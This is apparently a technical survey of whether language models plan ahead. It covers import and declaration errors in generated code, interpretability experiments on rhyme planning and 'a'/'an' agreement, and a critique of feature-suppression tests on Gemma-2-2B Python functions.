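A safe default is harder to find when choosing between `def` and `async def`. Python allows `await`, which pauses a function until other work is done, only inside an async function. Making every function async would allow `await` in all of them, but an ordinary call to an async function does not run its body. A model that has already written plain `def` can use a blocking operation instead, but other tasks may then have to wait.

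Parameter lists would be a good natural test of planning, since a missing parameter is awkward to add once the model is writing the function's body. The TypeScript benchmarks don't test this because their prompts include the header.

Rust also has forward-looking choices in which no keyword is involved. Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, give an example in which a function has to remove the header from a message. A simplified version, with a header of eight bytes, looks like this:

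```rust
let tag = &text[..8];
text.drain(..8);
let urgent = tag.starts_with("HIGH");
```

The `&` in the first line makes `tag` a reference to part of the message, not a copy, and the second line deletes that part. The first line would be correct if nothing used `tag` after the deletion, but the third line does, so the compiler rejects the function. Copying the header with `.to_string()` is safe whether or not `tag` is used later, but it takes some extra time and memory.

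Constrained decoding handles this mistake badly because it cannot change text that the model has already written. When the model writes `tag` on the third line, the checker has to reject the `.` that should follow, so the model can only extend `tag` into a longer name that the program will define later. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues instead propose a tool that closes the unfinished program with placeholders, runs the normal compiler on it, and returns any error to the model. The model can then rewrite the first line, so it has less need to foresee what comes later. In tests with seven models on Rust projects, the tool reduced compilation errors and improved correctness in most settings, compared with waiting for the complete file before compiling.

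### Missing imports and undefined names

Imports look like a better test of anticipation, because they usually come first and a program often fails without them. Python accepts an import almost anywhere, provided that it runs before the code that needs it. Java requires imports to appear above the class, although code can use a full name such as `java.util.List` instead. Go is the strictest of the three, because imports must come before all other declarations, and both missing and unused imports are errors. However, none of the error counts below covers Go.

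In the most recent count, *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) found at least one faulty import in 84 of 100 Python files that models including Mistral and DeepSeek had written with fast-changing libraries.

| Error | Cases | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong path to a real component | 93 | 81 |
| Missing import | 79 | 54 |
| Import of something that does not exist | 28 | 25 |
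| Outdated import | 17 | 17 |
| Unused import | 11 | 9 |

The largest group mostly reflects outdated knowledge. In a separate example, GPT-5.2 wrote a program of about 60 lines that answers questions about a PDF. It imported the kinds of component that such a program needs, but tried to import three of them from their old locations in the library. The model could anticipate what to import without a plan, because the prompt named the library and the task, and programs of this type tend to use the same parts.

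Missing and unused imports are more plausible signs of failed anticipation. A model that guessed badly at the top of the file should omit imports it later needs and include ones it never uses. Majdoub and colleagues found seven times as many missing imports as unused ones. This does not prove that the models guessed too cautiously, because a model is more likely to use an import that is already in the text. Some badly guessed imports may have shaped the code below them and so were not counted as unused.

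Nogueira and colleagues provide a much larger sample from programming-contest problems. Missing imports made up 56.6% of compilation errors in C++, 35.5% in C, 20.5% in Rust and 8.1% in Java. They attribute the differences to how much each language supplies without an import. In one example, GPT-4.1-mini used the type `uint32_t` without including `<cstdint>`. *PROBE* (2026), which describes the benchmark behind the data, gives a similar case of a program using `std::function` without including `<functional>`.

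Models may make many of these errors because they copy habits from their training code. Some C++ compilers accept a program with a missing header because another header happens to include it, so people publish code with the same gap. Nogueira and colleagues also suggest that some models may have trained on more contest submissions that lack their headers. The differences between models fit this explanation. Missing imports caused 532 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's 571 compilation errors in C++, but only one of the 102 made by GPT-oss:120b, a newer open model. The two models' ability to anticipate code is unlikely to differ by that much.

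Difficulty points the same way. If models left out imports because they could not foresee the program, harder problems should make the error more prominent. Instead, its share of compilation errors fell from 38.9% on the easiest problems to 25.7% on the hardest. (Shares are an imperfect guide, since other kinds of error became more common.)

One result does support a role for anticipation. When Nogueira and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step before writing code, the share of missing imports in C++ fell from 56.6% to 40.7%. While reasoning, a model can list what the program will use, and it can then base the imports on that earlier text. But reasoning first could also encourage models to write complete files. Asking for the import block last would separate these explanations, because if a model still left out `<cstdint>` after writing all the code that used it, poor anticipation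 could not be the reason.

Undefined names are even harder to interpret. *PROBE* includes a Java program that declares the constant `MOD` inside one function and then uses it in another, where it does not exist. The error may reflect a failure to predict the second use and declare `MOD` for the whole class. It may instead reflect a failure to check, when writing the second function, where `MOD` had been declared. The second function also had a parameter `m`, which may well have been meant for this value, so checking the earlier code would probably have been enough to avoid the error.

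In the contest data, undeclared variables rose from 4.4% of compilation errors on the easiest problems to 9.1% on the second-hardest level, then fell slightly on the hardest. Nogueira and colleagues attribute the rise to complex programs having more variables. Having more variables would make it harder to remember earlier declarations as much as to anticipate later ones. Feedback from failed tests led to a fully correct program in 5.3% of cases with undeclared variables, compared with 12.4% of cases with missing imports. Adding an import is a local repair, but fixing an undeclared variable may require the model to work out how the rest of the program uses it.

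In *Developer-LLM Conversations*, Zhong, Zou and Adams (2025) studied code from real chats. Among exchanges that stayed on one Python task for at least five turns, the share with an undefined variable rose from 23.5% to 32.8%. Many of these snippets were probably meant to fit into a file the user already had, which may well have defined the missing names. The benchmark *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (2024) has models reuse their own solution to a simpler problem. Apart from failed tests, undefined names were the main source of errors, even though the prompt gave information about the function to reuse.

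Software often supplies the imports after the model has written the code. *YATE* (2025), a tool for generating Java tests, analyses the project to find and insert a test's missing imports. *Scalable, Validated Code Translation of Entire Projects using Large Language Models* (2024) describes a system that translates Go into Rust and works out the imports between a project's own files from their dependencies. A coding agent can also add missing imports by running the program, reading the error and editing the top of the file.

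## Rhyme and agreement in ordinary language

In ordinary language, too, the right word sometimes depends on a later one. A line of verse has to lead up to its rhyme, and an English writer has to choose "an" before writing "accountant". These cases are easier to study than most code, because a researcher can say in advance which later word matters and roughly where it will appear.

Rhyme imposes both backward-looking and forward-looking constraints. The first line of a couplet sets the sound that the second must end on, so the second line's last word depends on earlier text, much like a closing bracket. The words before it must lead to a rhyming word and still make sense. A model that rhymes may have planned the line, or it may have written most of it without regard to the rhyme and then chosen a last word to fit.

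### The rabbit couplet

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, combining rhyme and meaning only at the last word. To check, they used a transcoder with 30 million features to draw an *attribution graph*, which traces an output back through the features that contributed to it.

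The graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline after the first line, before the model had written anything. At that newline, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These features promoted "rabbit" at the end of the next line.

An attribution graph describes a simplified copy of a model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the explanation on the model itself. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from another poem, one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the newline.

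They also examined the word "like" in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features at the newline made "like" more probable by promoting features for comparisons. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model changed its wording to suit the other candidate, "habit", and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This is evidence for both parts of planning, because the early representation affected the final word and the words leading to it.

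In a broader test, they injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". With "green" injected, the next line was "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme, although its earlier words set up "green". In another result, "who tried to be helpful and green", the earlier words do much less to set up the ending. The 70% figure counts both as successes, so it measures forward planning but not how often the rest of the line adapted.

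The experiment shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does, since planned-word features appeared in only about half of the poems. Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Outsiders cannot repeat the work directly, because Anthropic has published neither the model nor the transcoder.

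### Rhyme in open models

Maar and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a method that needs no transcoder. They collected first lines for ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "night". For a pair of families, they averaged the hidden states at one position over 85 lines from each and built a steering vector from the difference:

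**s** = 1.5 × (mean **h** for the new rhyme − mean **h** for the original rhyme)

They added this vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it, and let the model write the second line. After a first line ending in "reddish brick", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When they steered it towards words that rhyme with "pain", it favoured "enduring sun and rain".

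Steering on the last word worked in every model. In all but the models that rhymed worst, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

The last-word results can't support a conclusion that strong. Suppose a model improvises, choosing a rhyme only at the end of line two, when it attends to "brick". Making the hidden state at "brick" resemble the one at "pain" would change the rhyme in this model too. Last-word steering shows where the model gets the required sound, but not whether the information there is part of a plan or just the original cue.

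The newline is a better place to test because it has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information there must come from earlier tokens. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

Ma and Rui reached a similar result by activation patching. They used pairs of prompts with different rhymes, such as the same first line ending in "fright" or "fear". They patched one position at a time and counted how often the second line took the other prompt's rhyme. The table gives the rates for patching all layers at once, each based on 100 generated lines.

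| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B scored above 7% at the newline. Replacing the hidden state with zeros, or with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather, produced almost none of the new rhymes, so disturbing the model was not enough to cause them.

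Patching one layer at a time showed how Gemma-3-27B differs. In its early layers, the last word controls the rhyme. Around layer 30, the last word's effect weakens and the newline begins to control the rhyme instead, with its effect peaking at 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the newline. Patching only this route changed the rhyme in 57% of lines.

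The researchers' probes could predict the rhyme at the newline even in some models where patching there had little effect. To check whether this was unusual, the researchers tried to predict ordinary text eight tokens ahead, roughly the distance from the newline to the rhyme, and did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

Both sets of experiments found that the last word matters in nearly all models and that the newline matters in Gemma 3 27B. Their conclusions differ mainly on whether control from the last word counts as planning.

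Even in Gemma 3 27B, the newline may hold only a copy of the sound that line two has to match. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the last word or the newline alone, the model still rhymed well. It stopped rhyming well only when they blocked both. Ma and Rui counted rhymes but did not measure whether the model chose the rest of the line to lead up to them, so their result shows that the newline controls a later sound. This is weaker evidence of planning than the change from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit".

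### Random directions and minimal pairs

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested how far the Claude result carries over to four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin paired the models with publicly available transcoders and repeated the suppress-and-inject test at every position in a poem that stopped just before its final word.

In all seven combinations, steering worked at only one position, which was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme word. This looks like the result from Claude 3.5 Haiku, except that in Haiku the position was the newline. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting a feature for "around" at the final token raised that word's probability from almost zero to 0.48, while injecting it at any newline had no effect.

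A reviewer objected that steering next to the output might always have the largest effect, whatever direction the experimenter adds. Jacopin tested this in three of the combinations:

1. In place of the injected feature, Jacopin used ten random features from the same layer and, separately, ten random directions of the same length.
2. The suppressed features and the steering strength stayed the same.
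3. At every position, Jacopin recorded the probability of the intended rhyme word. For the random features, Jacopin also recorded the probability of the word that each one most strongly promotes.

Random features also had their largest effect at the final token. A random feature there raised the probability of the word it most promotes in 10 of 10 trials in Gemma, 9 of 10 in Llama and 6 of 10 in Qwen. But no random feature in Gemma gave that word a probability above 0.000004, compared with 0.48 for the real feature. No random feature or direction raised the intended word's probability above 0.00007 in any model.

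If steering works best right next to the output, its location is therefore weak evidence about where a model chooses its rhyme. This objection applies less to the Claude experiment, where steering worked several words before the rhyme.

A prompt that stops just before the rhyme also leaves the model little to plan. Jacopin therefore ended the prompt at the newline after line three of a four-line poem, steered the model there, and let it write all of line four. This produced 8,640 lines over 36 runs, including unsteered lines for comparison.

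The intervention had a strong effect, but only on the next word, which was usually the injected word. In Gemma 2 2B, "around" was the first word of 703 of 720 steered lines and of none of the 720 unsteered ones. A typical steered line, "Around the beach he soon found out", begins with the injected word but keeps the poem's original rhyme.

These experiments depend on finding the right features, so Jacopin also ran a patching test that uses no transcoder. The test used a *minimal pair*, two prompts that differ only in the last word of line three, which sets the rhyme for line four. Jacopin took the hidden states at the newline after line three from one prompt, used them to replace the corresponding states in the other prompt at every layer, and let the model write line four. Because the prompts otherwise matched, the patch could carry over little besides information about that last word.

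Out of 1,260 patched lines, 11 used the other prompt's rhyme, compared with 4 of 1,260 without patching. The difference could easily be chance, and the experiment was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%. The poem's own rhyme appeared in 384 patched lines and 357 unpatched ones, so the patch did not disrupt the original rhyme either.

Three further checks support the method. Patching a prompt with its own hidden state changed nothing. Patching from a prompt with a different last word but the same rhyme did not significantly change how often the model rhymed. Patching in the middle of the line, before the two prompts differ, also had no effect.

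The newline contained some relevant information. The hidden states from the two prompts differed there, and the patch increased the number of times the model began line four with the other prompt's last word from 4 to 33. But that information hardly affected the rhyme several words later.

This is good evidence that Gemma 2 2B does not depend on the newline for its rhymes. It does not rule out a plan stored at the last word of line three, which the patch left in place. The result also covers only one model, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely on these poems to test. Jacopin treats the findings as limiting where the Claude result applies, not as refuting it. They fit Nainani and colleagues' finding that Gemma 2 2B improvised a couplet.

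### Whether the line prepares for its rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen directly tested lookahead in rhyming in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They used 985 first lines on 43 topics, and the largest model completed about 60% of them with an exact rhyme.

The attribution graphs showed that the larger models usually begin the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching line ending cause the model to attend back to the end of line one. This retrieves the sound needed for the rhyme, and the model produces a word that matches it. Strengthening these features early in line two made most models produce the rhyme more than two tokens too soon.

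Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of line one and strengthened those for another. The 8B and 14B models produced the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, and many of the words before it changed as well. To find out whether those changes prepared for the new rhyme, they compared two versions of line two without its last word:

- the line that the model had originally written
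- the line that it wrote while they steered it towards the new rhyme

Steering changed the wording of the line but did not make it suit the new rhyme much better. A line that prepared for the new rhyme should have made that rhyme easier to reach, but with steering still on, the model produced it as often after the unsteered line as after the steered one. With steering off, the model still produced the original rhyme after the steered line in nearly 60% of cases.

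Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a different test. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked each model to supply the missing word. In every model, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance, which they take as evidence that the rest of the line had been written to fit the rhyme.

A model that improvises could also pass this test by choosing a final word that rhymes and fits what it has already written. The earlier words in the line would then help to predict the final word, even though the model did not choose them to lead to it. Hanna and Ameisen avoid this problem by comparing two lines for the same rhyme.

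The steering experiments by Maar and colleagues give better evidence, because they changed which words the model preferred before the rhyme. But in Gemma2 9B, the two attention heads that carried much of this effect mattered mostly towards the end of the line. This suggests that the model prepares for the rhyme over a few words, such as "sun and rain", more than over a whole line.

Hanna and Ameisen found signs of the same thing in their larger models. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word activated shortly before a set phrase, such as a "night" feature before "in the night". They strengthened such features while the models continued children's stories. Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, remained coherent and adapted their wording to it.

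### Why the rhyme results disagree

The experiments used different ways of choosing what to change, and they counted different things as success.

| Study | Largest model | What the researchers changed | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features traced back from a rhyme word | The line ends in the injected word |
| Maar and colleagues | 32B | Average difference between two rhyme families | The line ends in the new rhyme family |
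| Ma and Rui | 70B | Whole hidden states | The line ends in the other prompt's rhyme |
| Hanna and Ameisen | 14B for steering | Features for the sound of the rhyme | The new rhyme appears and the line suits it |
| Jacopin | 2.6B | Features that promote a rhyme word, then whole hidden states | The line ends in the new rhyme family |

Model size explains part of the disagreement. Jacopin estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is between 100 and 1,000 times larger than the open models in those tests, and the open model with the clearest newline effect has 27 billion parameters. But size alone is not enough, since Gemma2 9B showed an effect and the larger Llama-3.1-70B showed almost none. Differences in training or architecture probably matter too, but none of these experiments shows which.

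Lindsey and colleagues worked backwards from a completed rhyme to the features that had helped produce it. Jacopin instead searched for features whose directions promote rhyming words, which favours features that act just before the model writes a word. This search could miss a planning feature that works mainly by activating other features. Patching whole hidden states avoids this problem, so Jacopin's null result for Gemma 2 2B does not rest on the search alone.

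Steering strength is another source of variation. Lindsey and colleagues did not report a numerical strength, and Jacopin found that the best value ranged from 1 to 25 across the models and transcoders. In one case, replacing a single injected feature raised the target word's probability from 3.5 times its normal value to 33,860 times, although it stayed below 1%.

Maar and colleagues multiplied every steering vector by 1.5, but the vectors' lengths vary widely between models. Jacopin measured a length of 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. In Jacopin's partial replication, steering lowered the rate of rhyming from 60% to 30% in Llama 3.2 3B but raised it by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B. A fixed multiplier therefore makes comparisons between models unreliable.

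The definition of success can reverse a result. In Jacopin's experiment with "around", the number of lines ending in that rhyme family rose from 21 of 720 to 38, but some of those lines repeated the injected word. The number of lines in that rhyme family without "around" fell from 17 to 0.

It also matters whether a model plans a specific word or only a sound. Maar and colleagues tried to steer the second line towards either "night" or "light", which rhyme. They could change the probability of a particular word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Open models may therefore represent the rhyme's sound without choosing the word, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for individual words.

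The results suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans individual rhyme words and that the larger open models do some short-range preparation. For the smallest models, the evidence can be explained equally well by planning or by the model looking back for a rhyme when it reaches the end of the line.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Agreement gives a clearer test than rhyme, because the later word leaves only one correct form for the earlier one. Hanna and Ameisen built three tasks of this kind:

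| Task | Text so far | Next word | Planned word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant |
| "is" or "are" | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 |
| "el" or "la" in Spanish | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo |

The article task had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, and 105 of the answers needed "an". Each prompt began with a completed example to show the expected format.

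When "a" was correct, all the models chose it more than 80% of the time. But "a" is much more common than "an" in English, so a model could do this by defaulting to "a". The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". When "an" was correct, the 4B and 8B models sometimes chose it, and only the 14B model chose it more than 80% of the time.

On the verb task, models became reliable at a smaller size. Every model could produce "are", the more common answer. Models below 8B mostly failed to produce "is", while the 8B and 14B models chose it correctly every time.

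The smaller models could do the subtraction, but they did not use the result to choose the verb that came before it. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct verb, every model gave the right number. The smaller models still gave the right number after the wrong verb, writing phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

Unlike the smaller models, the 14B and 32B models often changed the number to fit a wrong verb. They tended to write "1" after a mistaken "is", which made the sentence grammatical but the arithmetic wrong.

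To see how the successful models chose an article, Hanna and Ameisen looked just before the article for features that represented the planned noun. They counted a feature if it promoted the noun, or if the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most strongly. In the 14B model, features for "accountant" activated features for "an", which promoted that article.

They tested this explanation with two interventions:

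- Where a model had chosen correctly, they set its planning features to zero. This made "an" less likely but hardly affected "a".
- Where a model had chosen wrongly, they increased its planning features to five times their normal activity. This greatly improved the choice of "an", including in the 4B and 8B models.

As a baseline, they did the same to randomly chosen active features. Setting these to zero sometimes did harm, but increasing them did not help, so the improvement depended on which features they changed.

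A simpler explanation was still possible. The direction for "accountant" might happen to align partly with the direction that raises the model's output score for "an". Strengthening the feature would then raise that score directly, without any intermediate step that determined the article.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all the model's other features fixed, so the planning features could affect the scores only directly. Setting them to zero did less harm than when the other features could change, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped. Most of the effect therefore passes through other features, as expected if the model uses the noun to work out the article.

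Another objection is that the model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit, much as a tokenizer treats `)))` as one token. But the interventions also worked on "is 1 dog", where this explanation is less plausible because the number comes from a subtraction.

The mid-sized 4B and 8B models had far fewer active planning features when they wrongly wrote "a" than when they correctly wrote "an". Boosting these features repaired many of the errors, so the models seem to have already had the link from noun to article. They often failed to represent the noun strongly enough before producing the article.

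### How far agreement planning extends

Planning for "an" did not carry over to every similar task. In Spanish, no model chose "la" correctly more than 60% of the time. Planning features were scarce, and changing them had little effect. Some of these features represented the noun in English, which gives no information about its gender in Spanish.

The models did better in Chinese, where a measure word between a number and a noun depends on the noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle". In ten sentences, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one planned noun with those for another. This produced the measure word for the new noun in 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52.2% in the best.

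Training seems to affect which kinds of agreement a model plans. At 1.7 billion parameters and above, models without instruction tuning chose "an" more reliably than the tuned versions but were much worse at choosing "is", even though they could do the arithmetic. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the article task resembles pretraining text, while instruction tuning emphasises mathematics.

Maar and colleagues found related effects in all 23 of their models. They asked questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?" and steered each model towards "elephant" or "whale" before it answered. Both the noun and its article changed in the expected direction. But they built each steering vector from questions whose answers also differed in their articles, so the vector may have encoded the article directly. The experiments with noun features are therefore stronger evidence that the noun determines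 the article.

A smaller test with Gemma3 27B addresses part of this problem. The model read that there had been 7 keys and 4 were lost, and had to complete "Now there". When Maar and colleagues steered it towards the answer 1, it wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When they wrote "is" by hand, the model never continued with "1", so the steering vector must have affected the number by more than changing the verb. Steering worked unusually well on this prompt. Overall, it changed the answer from 3 to 1 in only 9% of cases.

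### Agreement as a model for declarations

Agreement is the closest match in ordinary language to choosing a declaration such as `const` or `let`. In both cases, a model has to choose between a few short forms before the reason for the choice appears, and the prompt often contains enough information to infer it.

Rhyme is a looser match for code than agreement is. Many different lines can lead to the same rhyme, and a poet can often repair an awkward line by changing its last word. Agreement, like a declaration in code, usually has a definite answer that an experimenter can check one token at a time.

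The agreement results also show that tests for planning in code should use cases that require the less common form. Choosing "a" revealed little because models could do it by default, and the same would apply to whichever keyword a model normally prefers. An experimenter should also check that the model can write the later code, since the small models that wrote "there are 1 dog" had the right number but used the wrong verb.

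The larger Qwen models often changed the number to suit a wrong verb, just as a coding model can avoid reassigning a name it wrongly declared with `const`. A test that only checks whether the earlier and later choices agree would miss both mistakes.

Writing "a" before "accountant" is always an error, but `let` works whether or not the variable is reassigned, so training puts less pressure on a model to distinguish it from `const`. The planned noun also comes directly after its article, while the reassignment that requires `let` may be many lines away. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning several tokens ahead was rare even in their 14B model. In models of that size, a correct `let` is therefore more likely to come from the variable's name or the wording of the request than from a representation of a distant reassignment.

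## Short Python functions written by Gemma-2-2B

The most direct causal test of planning in code comes from Nainani and colleagues. They took short Python functions that the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B had written correctly for problems from MBPP, and searched the model's hidden states for features that promote a token from later in the function. Then they suppressed those features to see whether earlier tokens changed as well. They report that the model plans in some functions and improvises in others, but the evidence is much stronger for some functions than for others.

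### Two criteria for a plan

Suppose the text so far is *x*₀, …, *x*ₙ₋₁ and the model goes on to write *y*ₙ, …, *y*_N. The next token is *y*ₙ, and *y*ₘ is some later one. Take a feature with direction **w** in layer *l*, at a position *t* before *n*. Nainani and colleagues say the model is planning for *y*ₘ if this feature meets two criteria.

*Future-token encoding* means that the logit lens, applied to **w**, puts *y*ₘ among the *K* highest-scoring tokens. In their worked examples *K* is ten.

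*Precursor influence* means that for some strength α > 0, replacing the hidden state **h** at layer *l* and position *t* with **h** − α**w** and generating the text again has three effects:

1. The next token *y*ₙ changes.
2. At least one token between *y*ₙ and *y*ₘ changes.
3. The token *y*ₘ no longer appears in the output.

The first two effects resemble what Hanna and Ameisen call backward planning, and the third resembles their forward planning. But backward planning requires the earlier tokens to prepare for the later one, while precursor influence only requires them to change. This difference matters because steering changed the wording of Qwen's couplets without making it suit the new rhyme. These criteria are stricter than Hanna and Ameisen's in one respect, because the second effect requires at least one token between *y*ₙ and *y*ₘ, so choosing "an" because of "accountant" would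 not count as planning.

Each combination of layer, feature and position gets one of four labels:

| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Planning | The feature meets both criteria for a later token that is not already in the text. |
| Improvisation | The feature promotes a later token, but suppressing it matters only just before the model writes that token. |
| Neither | The feature promotes none of the later tokens. |
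| Can't say | The later token is already in the text, or suppression turns the output into nonsense. |

"Neither" does not mean unimportant. Such a feature may keep track of syntax or formatting, for example.

Nainani and colleagues do not present the definitions as complete, and they list the assumptions behind them. They assume, for example, that a feature whose top tokens include *y*ₘ is related to *y*ₘ, and that subtracting a feature suppresses the concept it represents.

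### Searching for planning features

Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, and the sparse autoencoders supply 16,384 features for each. With 100 tokens of text, that makes about 43 million combinations, too many to test one by one. (The paper gives 4.2 million.) The search therefore narrows them down:

1. Estimate how much each feature at each position contributes to the next token. Keep the smallest set that still recovers at least 60% of the original prediction when everything else is set to zero. This *circuit* usually has 20,000 to 30,000 members.
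2. Within the circuit, keep the features at earlier positions that promote some later token. Group those that promote the same token into clusters, which have about 50 members on average.
3. Subtract a whole cluster at once, at a range of strengths, and check for precursor influence.
4. If the cluster passes, work backwards through the positions where it is active to find the earliest feature whose removal still deletes the later token. Record this as the first moment of planning.
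5. Test the remaining features just before the model writes the later token. Those that matter only there count as improvisation.

Even with these shortcuts, steering took about 240 of the 250 GPU-hours used, which helps explain why the study covers one small model and short programs.

The filter in step 2 does little to exclude common tokens. A circuit with 25,000 members, each with ten top tokens, yields 250,000 entries. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so an average token would appear about once even if the lists were random. Digits are far more common in text than the average token, so features that promote "1" or "2" are probably easy to find in almost any circuit. The method therefore relies mostly on precursor influence.

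### The "1" in a sorting function

One problem asks for a function that sorts a list of tuples by their second value. The tuples pair a school subject with a mark, such as `('English', 88)`. Without its docstring (the description at the top of the function), the instruction-tuned model's answer is:

```python
def subject_marks(marks):
    return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])
```

The `key` argument tells Python what to compare, and `x[1]` is the second value because Python counts from 0.

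Nainani and colleagues examined the model just after it had written `sorted(marks`. The next token was the comma, and the digit `1` came eight tokens after it. They found a cluster of features that promote "1" and subtracted it at strength 80. The model then closed the bracket instead of writing the comma:

```python
    return sorted(marks)
```

This version runs, but it sorts the subjects alphabetically and fails the tests. All three effects appeared. The comma changed, the tokens after it changed, and the "1" disappeared. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model wrote the comma because it was planning to write "1".

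The digit 1 appears nowhere in the prompt or the tests, so the model did not copy it. But this example has the same weakness as the "Austin" example, because the comma does not depend on the "1" in particular. Sorting by the third value would need the same comma, followed by `x[2]`. To choose the comma, the model only needs the information that the default order is wrong and that some `key` must follow.

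Comparing two prompts that differ only in the words "second" and "third" would help show whether the model plans the index. If it does, the features that control the comma should promote "1" for "second" and "2" for "third". If the same features control the comma in both prompts, they more likely represent the need for a `key`.

The earliest feature in the cluster is, surprisingly, in layer 0, the first layer, at the word `sorted`. The model has applied only one round of attention at that point, so the feature probably reflects the word `sorted` itself more than a worked-out solution. In Python, an index in square brackets often follows `sorted`, and a feature that reflects this pattern would promote "1" whatever the task. The logit lens is also least reliable in early layers, because 25 more layers will process the feature's output before the model predicts the next token.

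### The "2" in the tetrahedral formula

The *n*th tetrahedral number is the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with *n* layers, and it equals *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. Asked for a function that computes it, the model wrote:

```python
def tetrahedral_number(n):
    if n <= 0:
        return 0
    elif n == 1:
        return 1
    else:
        return (n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6
```

The experiment concerns the first opening bracket on the last line. Suppressing features that promote "2" made the model end the function differently:

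```python
        return tetrahedral_number(n-1) + 1
```

The function now calls itself and adds 1 each time, so it returns *n*. For *n* = 5 it gives 5 instead of 35. (The appendix that prints this output lists the suppressed token as "1". But "1" occurs twice in the new line, so suppressing it would have failed the third condition. The "2" named in the main text fits the result.)

Nainani and colleagues argue that the model writes the bracket because it plans to write the "2" in `(n + 2)`. But the outer brackets in this formula are optional. Python evaluates multiplication and division from left to right, so `n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) // 6` gives the same result. Nothing later in the formula makes the bracket necessary, so it does not require lookahead, the possibility discussed in an earlier section for brackets that group terms. By writing the bracket, the model begins a formula rather than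 a call to `tetrahedral_number`. It may have planned that choice, but the plan could be to use the formula, with "2" as one of several tokens that come with it.

A more serious problem is that the search places the first moment of planning too early, at layer 0 on the word "find" (position 18). The prompt first calls the model an expert programmer, then gives a task that begins "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". Gemma-2-2B passes information only from left to right, so its hidden state at "find" cannot depend on the word "tetrahedral" or any of the tests. That state is the same for every problem whose prompt is identical up to that word, including one about divisible tuples in the same study, so it cannot contain a plan for `(n + 2)`.

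Suppressing a feature at "find" can still change the program, because every later position can retrieve information from that word. Another member of the cluster, at a position after the task description, may also represent a real plan. But in this case, the search found the earliest position where interference could change the result, not the moment when planning began.

### "sort" in the largest-number task

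Another problem is to form the largest possible number from a list of digits, so `[4,5,6,1]` should give 6541. The model's solution starts with `digits.sort()`, which puts the digits in ascending order. A loop then reads them from last to first, using the index `n-i-1`, and joins them into one number.

When Nainani and colleagues suppressed features that promote "sort", at strength 60, the model wrote a different function. The new version starts with `max_num = 0`, compares each digit with the largest one so far, and returns the largest single digit, which is 6 for the same list. This is a sensible program for an easier problem, so general damage to the model probably did not cause the change.

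The location is plausible too. The earliest feature is in layer 17, at the indentation just before the function's first line, when the model had read the whole problem. The first token of that line was `digits`, and `sort` came two tokens later. (In a later passage the paper gives the target as "digits". However, "digits" is already in the prompt, and the printed experiment suppresses "sort".)

In the best of the three examples, a feature that promotes "sort" affected whether the line began with `digits`, the word that has to come before `.sort()`. The distance from `digits` to `sort` is short, about the same as in the agreement tasks where the larger Qwen models planned. The feature may represent the operation of sorting more than the token "sort", but Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning covers concepts as well as tokens.

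### When the next token decides the rest

In all three functions, the experiment intervenes where the program could continue in one of two ways. The model either writes a comma or closes the bracket, starts a formula or a recursive call, or sorts the list or loops through it. If the model makes the other choice, most of the original tokens no longer fit. For example, the code has no use for an index after `sorted(marks)`. The third effect of precursor influence, the disappearance of the later token, therefore often follows from the first.

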